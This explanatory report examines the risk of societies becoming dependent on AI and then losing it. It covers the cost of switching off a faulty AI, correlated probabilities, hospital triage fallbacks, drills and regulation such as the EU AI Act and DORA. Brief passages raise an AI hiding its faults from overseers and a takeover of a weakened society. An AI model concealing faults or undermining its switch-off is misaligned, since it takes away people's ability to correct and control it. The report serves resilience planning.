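Even a failed recovery may only be a slow one. Sienicki and Sienicki separate a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation from three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human control over the future. Evidence for the first is not evidence for the others. For the part of the risk that passes through a catastrophe, they write

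chance of a permanent outcome = chance of the catastrophe × chance that it becomes permanent

For example, if an AI failure had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and one in 20 such catastrophes became permanent, the chance of a permanent catastrophe from AI failure would be 0.05%. These numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki give none.

They also point out that a society that has not recovered by some date may still be able to recover later. Anyone who argues that a collapse would be permanent has to explain what would keep the survivors from rebuilding. Forgetting how to run things without AI is a weak explanation on its own, because people worked out how to run power stations and hospitals once before, with fewer books to help them. The explanation is stronger if the AI is still active and hostile.

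The distinction matters less for the other kind of catastrophe in this threat model, the death of a large share of a population, because a country could lose half its people even if it rebuilt everything within 30 years.

### The cost of switching off a dangerous AI

Dependence can do harm even if the AI never stops. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an institution may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch an AI off but still have to keep it running because it has no other way to do the work.

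Suppose a hospital network suspects that its prescribing AI has a dangerous fault. If the fault is real, another week of use will kill 100 patients. Switching the AI off for a week while engineers investigate will cause delays and mistakes that kill one patient if the hospitals have kept a good fallback and 20 if they have not. The network should therefore switch the AI off once it thinks the chance of a fault is above 1% if it has a good fallback, or above 20% if it does not. At a 10% chance, managers who care only about saving lives would switch the AI off if they had a good fallback and keep using it if they did not.

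The figures are invented, but the Pentagon's experience suggests that the pressure is real. Air Force Times reported that some military users were slow to give up Claude, which they thought better than the alternatives, and that others were preparing to return to it once the dispute ended. The defence secretary had ordered them to stop using it within six months. A hospital manager with a vague suspicion and no deadline would find it much easier to wait.

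A second model without the same fault would make switching off the AI less disruptive. Engineers could also switch off one function at a time if they knew where the fault was. Neither option helps much if people suspect that the AI is hiding something, because they then don't know which functions or other models to trust. Abrupt failure and AI takeover overlap most here, because a society that cannot cope without its AI for a week can no longer rely on switching it off, which is one of the main defences against an AI that misbehaves.

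### Harms that weaken the response

Harms unrelated to outages could also make the links more likely. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), a philosophy paper from Oxford, explores how several harms from AI might combine into something much worse than their sum. It assumes a world much like today's, in which many people and institutions share power, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI pursues its goals without limit.

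The argument is mainly that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with the rest. It depends less on how particular pairs of harms interact. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments. Repeated cyberattacks could use up the people and money needed elsewhere, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people might not notice the damage, because they can pay to avoid it. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what is wrong.

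Bales sketches three routes to a permanent catastrophe, which he calls speculative: extreme concentration of power, a gradual handover of control to AI systems that serve narrow interests, and a takeover that succeeds because society is too weak to resist. In the second, deskilling is one reason people might be unable to take back control. None of the three begins with AI stopping. He mentions the closest match to this threat model only in a footnote, which describes a weakened society as more vulnerable to a disaster such as a pandemic or a nuclear war.

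Bales leaves out how AI could strengthen governments, hospitals and cyberdefence because he wants to describe how things could go wrong. His paper therefore can't be used to judge how likely that is. But it gives good reason to think that an AI failure would be more dangerous in some societies than in others, and that the more vulnerable societies would also be worse at every stage of dealing with it.

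### Why multiplying six probabilities misleads

That greatly affects any estimate of the whole chain. To illustrate with invented numbers, if an analyst gives each of the six links a 20% chance of holding, multiplying those chances gives 0.2 to the sixth power, or one in 15,625.

Now suppose the analyst's 20% is an average over two equally likely futures, one careless and one careful. In the careless future, institutions cut staff, stocks and second suppliers to save money, so every link is more likely to hold than in the careful one. Within each future, the links are independent.

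| Chance of each link in a careless future | Chance of each link in a careful future | Average for each link | Chance that all six hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 1 in 15,625 |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 1 in 2,740 |
| 38% | 2% | 20% | 1 in 664 |

The analyst estimates each link correctly in every row, but in the last row the product of those estimates is more than 20 times too low. Nearly all the risk comes from the careless future, where all six links are more likely together, and averaging each link separately misses this. Sienicki and Sienicki raise the same objection to multiplying the separate chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and loss of control.

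However strongly the links are correlated, the whole chain can't be more likely than its least likely link, so six links at 20% each have a combined probability of at most 20%. If the chance that an AI failure would spread far enough to kill a large share of a country is one in 10,000, no amount of correlation among the other links can raise the total above that.

Correlation can also make the whole chain less likely than the product of its links' separate probabilities. Frequent outages, for example, are a sign that AI services are unreliable, but they also give staff practice at working without AI and remind managers why they pay for a fallback. An analyst can avoid errors in both directions by estimating the probability of each link given that the earlier ones have occurred. For the last link, that means estimating how likely recovery is in a country that has let its fallback go, lost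 its AI for a month and seen the harm spread to its power supply, rather than how likely recovery is in general.

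## Building systems that fail gently

How well a country recovers from losing its AI depends partly on choices engineers and managers made years earlier. They decide, for example, whether a system stops all at once or degrades gracefully, losing its least important functions first.

Suppose a large emergency department uses AI for triage, deciding which patients to treat first. On a busy evening, 24 patients arrive every hour. The AI questions each patient, reads their medical records and suggests a priority, which a nurse checks. If the AI fails, the department has three simpler methods to fall back on, in order. All the figures are invented.

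| Method | What triggers it | What the service loses | Patients an hour for each nurse | Nurses needed for 24 patients an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AI model in the supplier's data centre | Normal operation | Nothing | 30 | 1 |
| Smaller model on the hospital's own server | The full model fails to answer three times in a row | Less common languages and the analysis of long medical records | 12 | 2 |
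| Fixed rules on a computer | The local server fails, or checks suggest that the AI is making errors | Everything except a few facts that a nurse types in, such as age, pulse and temperature | 7.5 | 4 |
| Nurse with a paper form | The computers or the power fail | Access to records and automatic reminders to check on waiting patients | 5 | 5 |

Each method can still pick out patients who cannot wait, which is the purpose of triage. The fixed rules are crude, so they should treat doubtful cases as urgent, even though this gives doctors more work. An alarm sounds at every change of method, which answers Bainbridge's objection to graceful degradation.

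The service should let a nurse who suspects a silent error skip the local model and switch straight to the fixed rules. Developers often train small models on the output of large ones, so the local model may share the full model's mistakes.

If every hospital went back to the full model as soon as the supplier restored service, they might overload it again, as the backlog of traffic did to Microsoft's restarted servers in November 2026. To avoid this, each hospital could wait half an hour plus a random delay.

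### One nurse and a paper form

After a few good years, the hospital cuts its triage staff to one nurse per shift, which is enough with the full model. That nurse would fall behind by 12 patients an hour with the local model, and by 19 working on paper.

After three hours of working on paper, 57 people would be waiting for triage, and a new arrival would wait more than 11 hours unless somebody noticed how ill they were. If one patient in 20 needs treatment within minutes, about three of the 57 would need it, and staff would not know which patients they were.

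The hospital could call in four more nurses. If they took two hours to arrive, 38 people would already be waiting. Five nurses can sort 25 patients an hour, but 24 more arrive in that time, so the queue would hardly shrink until the evening rush ended. If the nurses were out of practice and took 15 minutes over each patient instead of 12, they would sort only 20 an hour and the queue would keep growing. The hospital could also send ambulances to neighbouring hospitals, unless they had lost the same AI.

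The four extra nurses can work on the wards on normal days, as long as they know how to do triage and the hospital has decided what work they will drop in an emergency. But the plan for stepping down looks the same whether the hospital has one such nurse or five, so an inspector would have to read the rota too.

### Staged releases and separate suppliers

A staged release sends an update to a few machines first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of its customers first and waited an hour, about 85,000 machines would probably have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since begun releasing these files in stages.

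This is good evidence that staged release protects against faults that appear immediately. Staged release would not have caught Microsoft's defect, which did no visible harm for more than three months. It also depends on somebody watching. The GPS error of January 2016 spread one satellite at a time, in effect an accidental staged release, but nobody at the control station noticed for hours. A new triage model might need stages of several weeks, because a patient wrongly sent home may not come back for days.

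Suppliers with different infrastructure protect against another kind of failure. Form3, a British payments company, runs its service on several cloud providers at once, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). Because each provider is always in use, Form3 does not rely on an idle backup that may no longer work. But this arrangement needs spare capacity. If any two of three equal providers must be able to carry the whole load, each can normally run at no more than two-thirds of its capacity.

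Form3's description of its design is not evidence of how well the design works. Some Amazon customers moved their services out of the damaged Middle Eastern data centres within days, which is better evidence that separate infrastructure helps. Separate infrastructure does not protect against a fault in the customer's own software, because every provider runs a copy of that software.

### Switching systems off on purpose

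Netflix began deliberately shutting down its own servers after it started moving to Amazon's cloud around 2010. Its program Chaos Monkey stops random servers during working hours, when engineers are available to fix whatever breaks. Engineers who know that any server could be shut down have a strong reason to write software that keeps working without it. In a larger exercise, Chaos Kong, Netflix simulates the loss of a whole Amazon region and redirects its viewers to other regions.

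In September 2015, a fault in an Amazon database service disrupted many websites for several hours. Netflix reported only a brief problem and credited its exercises, which had tested the same kind of failure. This is the company's own account, and Netflix might have coped without the exercises. Still, most written recovery plans have not had such a test.

Switching off a hospital's AI as a test is riskier than interrupting a film, because it could hurt somebody. The hospital could run the first test on a quiet morning with all five nurses present, and turn the AI back on if more than ten people were waiting. Later tests could come at busier times and without warning, since airline pilots' recurrent training has shown that people learn little from a failure they expect.

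The nurses a hospital calls in might also work for another hospital across town, which would need them too in a general outage. Only a joint regional exercise would reveal the overlap.

### Practice and checks in the same hour

Regular work without AI preserves skill, and independent checks catch errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. A hospital can do both at once. The AI assesses every patient, but for one hour a week the nurses do not see its answers. They sort the patients on paper, and the computer alerts them only if the AI rates a patient as much more urgent than they do. Supervisors later review the disagreements, some of which will come from the nurses' mistakes and some from the AI's.

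Nobody knows how many patients a nurse has to sort each year to stay competent, but it is easier to calculate how many checks a hospital needs to catch an AI's errors. Suppose a hospital sees 300 patients a day and nurses independently assess 15 of them. A new error that affects one patient in ten would appear in the sample about three times every two days. An error that affects one in 200 would appear only about once every 13 days, and staff might dismiss a single case as a difference of opinion. A shared AI can spread an error to every hospital that uses it, but if 50 of those hospitals pooled their checks, the rarer error would appear nearly four times a day.

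The checks have to be independent of the AI. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, recommends training industrial staff to compare an AI's output with other evidence, such as temperature, vibration and voltage readings or their own senses. As with the GPS error, such checks work best where an instrument can show whether the output is correct, so they would help less in triage.

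### Faults that nobody planned for

Each step in the triage design handles a failure that somebody foresaw. David Woods, who studies how people and machines cope with trouble, uses the term "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to adapt when events go beyond such plans. He contrasts it with brittleness, the sudden collapse of a system pushed past its limits.

*Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), an essay on Woods's idea, explains that when a failure is completely new, operators have to work out what to do and change the system while it is running. Graceful degradation means falling back through planned steps, while graceful extensibility is the ability to invent steps outside the plan. If a chemical accident sent the hospital 200 patients during an AI outage, five nurses with paper forms would not be enough. The nurses might improvise by giving out coloured wristbands, having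 medical students take pulses and turning the canteen into a waiting area for mild cases.

AccComp's accountants improvised similarly by rebuilding their old program's method in spreadsheets, whereas Waymo's cars kept sending requests to an overwhelmed support team.

*There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020) sets out Woods's two starting assumptions, that resources are always finite and that change never stops. If he is right, no list of possible faults stays complete, and no organisation can afford a separate backup for each one. An organisation therefore needs some general slack, such as people with broad skills, spare time and permission to depart from the procedure. Managers looking for savings tend to see this slack as waste.

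The idea is hard to apply because it does not specify how much slack to keep, and a regulator can count nurses more easily than it can measure their ability to improvise. Surprise faults in a drill are probably the best available test of that ability. But an organisation should not rely on improvisation for failures it can foresee, because nurses who have to invent a paper form during an outage have less time for problems nobody could have planned for.

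### Proving that people can take over

One AI safety proposal would require operators of hazardous systems to prove they could run them for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with their current staff. It distinguishes a fallback that is only an entry in a risk register from a real one, in which operators know what should make them switch the AI off, a named person has the authority to do it, staff have practiced the changeover, and managers have watched them keep the system within safe limits.

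The proposal's main example is a chemical plant. Operators would switch the AI off or reduce it to giving advice if its data were corrupt, if conditions came close to a safety limit, or if experienced staff thought something was wrong. They would have a target, such as stabilizing the unit by hand within 30 minutes, and would record whether they met it. Afterwards the AI would return only as an adviser, and people would compare its suggestions with their own decisions.

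Most AI in chemical plants still works on top of older controls. Separate safety equipment shuts a unit down if the pressure or temperature gets too high, whatever the AI is doing. But in Japan, Yokogawa and JSR let an AI control part of a chemical plant by itself for 35 days. The proposal relies on evidence from aviation and medicine, and on an imagined exercise in which a junior operator has never run the equipment without AI. It does not show that operators at other chemical plants have already lost the ability to take over.

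The obvious objection is cost, which the proposal does not estimate. In the triage example, the cost seems to depend greatly on whether the hospital pays for practice or for standby staff. Running triage on paper for one hour a week requires four extra nurses for that hour, which at €40 each costs about €8,300 a year. Employing four extra nurses around the clock, only as standby, would cost about €1.4 million a year. But the weekly hour would give each of 50 nurses only about five hours' practice a year, and it would not provide extra staff if the AI failed during the night.

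Drills can also be dangerous. Running a high-pressure unit by hand might cause the accident that the drill is meant to prevent, so operators would need simulators for the riskiest parts. Many chemical plants can reach a safe state by shutting down. Such a plant has to prove that it can stop safely without AI, but it may not need to run for three days without it unless people depend on what the plant makes. A waterworks or an intensive care ward has a much stronger reason to pass the 72-hour test.

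People could never take over some tasks, such as checking ten million card payments a day, so strictly requiring a human fallback would ban automation that has been useful for decades. It would make more sense to let operators show that any fallback works, including simpler software, as long as it does not share the AI's likely faults.

Even a successful 72-hour test, though long compared with past AI outages, is too short to exhaust the staff or reveal a forgotten task that matters only at the end of the month.

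### What the law requires in December 2026

No major law yet requires hospitals or utilities to prove that they can work without AI. The closest requirements apply to finance.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Tested fallback or only a plan? | Many firms failing at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Most high-risk systems covered from December 2027 or August 2028 | Neither, though people must be able to stop the AI | No, they deal with one system at a time |
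| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | In force for finance since January 2025 | Tested plans, but not necessarily for work without AI | Yes, through oversight of critical suppliers |
| UK critical third parties regime | Nine suppliers designated since July 2026 | Tests by suppliers and financial firms, but not necessarily of work without AI | Yes, that is its main purpose |
| Guidance from CISA and partners | Published in December 2025, voluntary | Recommends a way back to manual control or older automation | No, it deals with one operator at a time |

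The AI Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" uses, including the triage of emergency patients. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to overrule it and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The article does not require the hospital to be able to triage patients after the system stops.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but makes backup and fail-safe plans optional by saying that robustness "may" come from them. A passage in the AI Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets the AI safely interrupt its own operation. A triage AI could therefore meet these requirements by shutting itself down cleanly, even if that left one nurse with 57 people waiting.

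These articles were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Systems already in service are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital that installed its triage AI in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules, though perhaps not for long, because suppliers often replace their models.

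The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps decide whether AI in a product or a power grid is high-risk. AI used only for efficiency or convenience does not count unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The exception for dangerous failures could matter a great deal, because dependence often begins with a tool that merely saves time. Losing a grid operator's forecasting AI may be only inconvenient while the human forecasters still work there, but it may become dangerous once they have retired.

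DORA goes further, but only for financial firms. A bank must have a tested exit plan for each technology supplier that supports a critical function. At least once a year, it must also test its plans for operating through a disruption. But the exit plan can be to move to another supplier, so the law does not ensure that anyone at the bank could do the work without AI.

Joshua Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026) covers the first annual report under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which attributes a third of technology failures to outside companies. Banks must keep registers of their technology contracts. Regulators used these to identify the most important suppliers and named 19 in November 2025, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Such registers could help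 show how much customers' suppliers have in common, which customers cannot work out alone.

The 19 designated suppliers include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December expected specialist AI developers to qualify in future but gave no timetable. Regulators can inspect a designated supplier, demand information and recommend changes. The banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans, and they also have to consider which AI model a product uses when they buy it from a software company.

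Britain's regime is similar. Wraight reports that the Treasury designated five suppliers on 17 November 2026, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, after designating four cloud companies in July. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Oversight covers only those of their services whose failure could affect many financial firms. Regulators require the suppliers to test how they would cope with severe disruption. Financial firms must separately set limits on how long their important services can be down and test whether they can stay within them.

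The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, but its details fit the threat model best. It warns that staff may lose the manual skills they would need if AI failed. It advises operators of industrial equipment to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI, include ways of bypassing the AI in their emergency plans, and ask suppliers whether a product can run without a constant internet connection. It does not set out how often staff should practise working without AI, how long they should be able to keep doing so, or what to do if a neighbouring utility has lost the same AI.

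Financial regulators can use their registers of contracts to find out which suppliers banks share, but not whether local hospitals and the grid operator use the same ones. A government could find out by asking hospitals and utilities for the same kind of list, with the underlying AI model named for each contract, and having one authority compare the lists.
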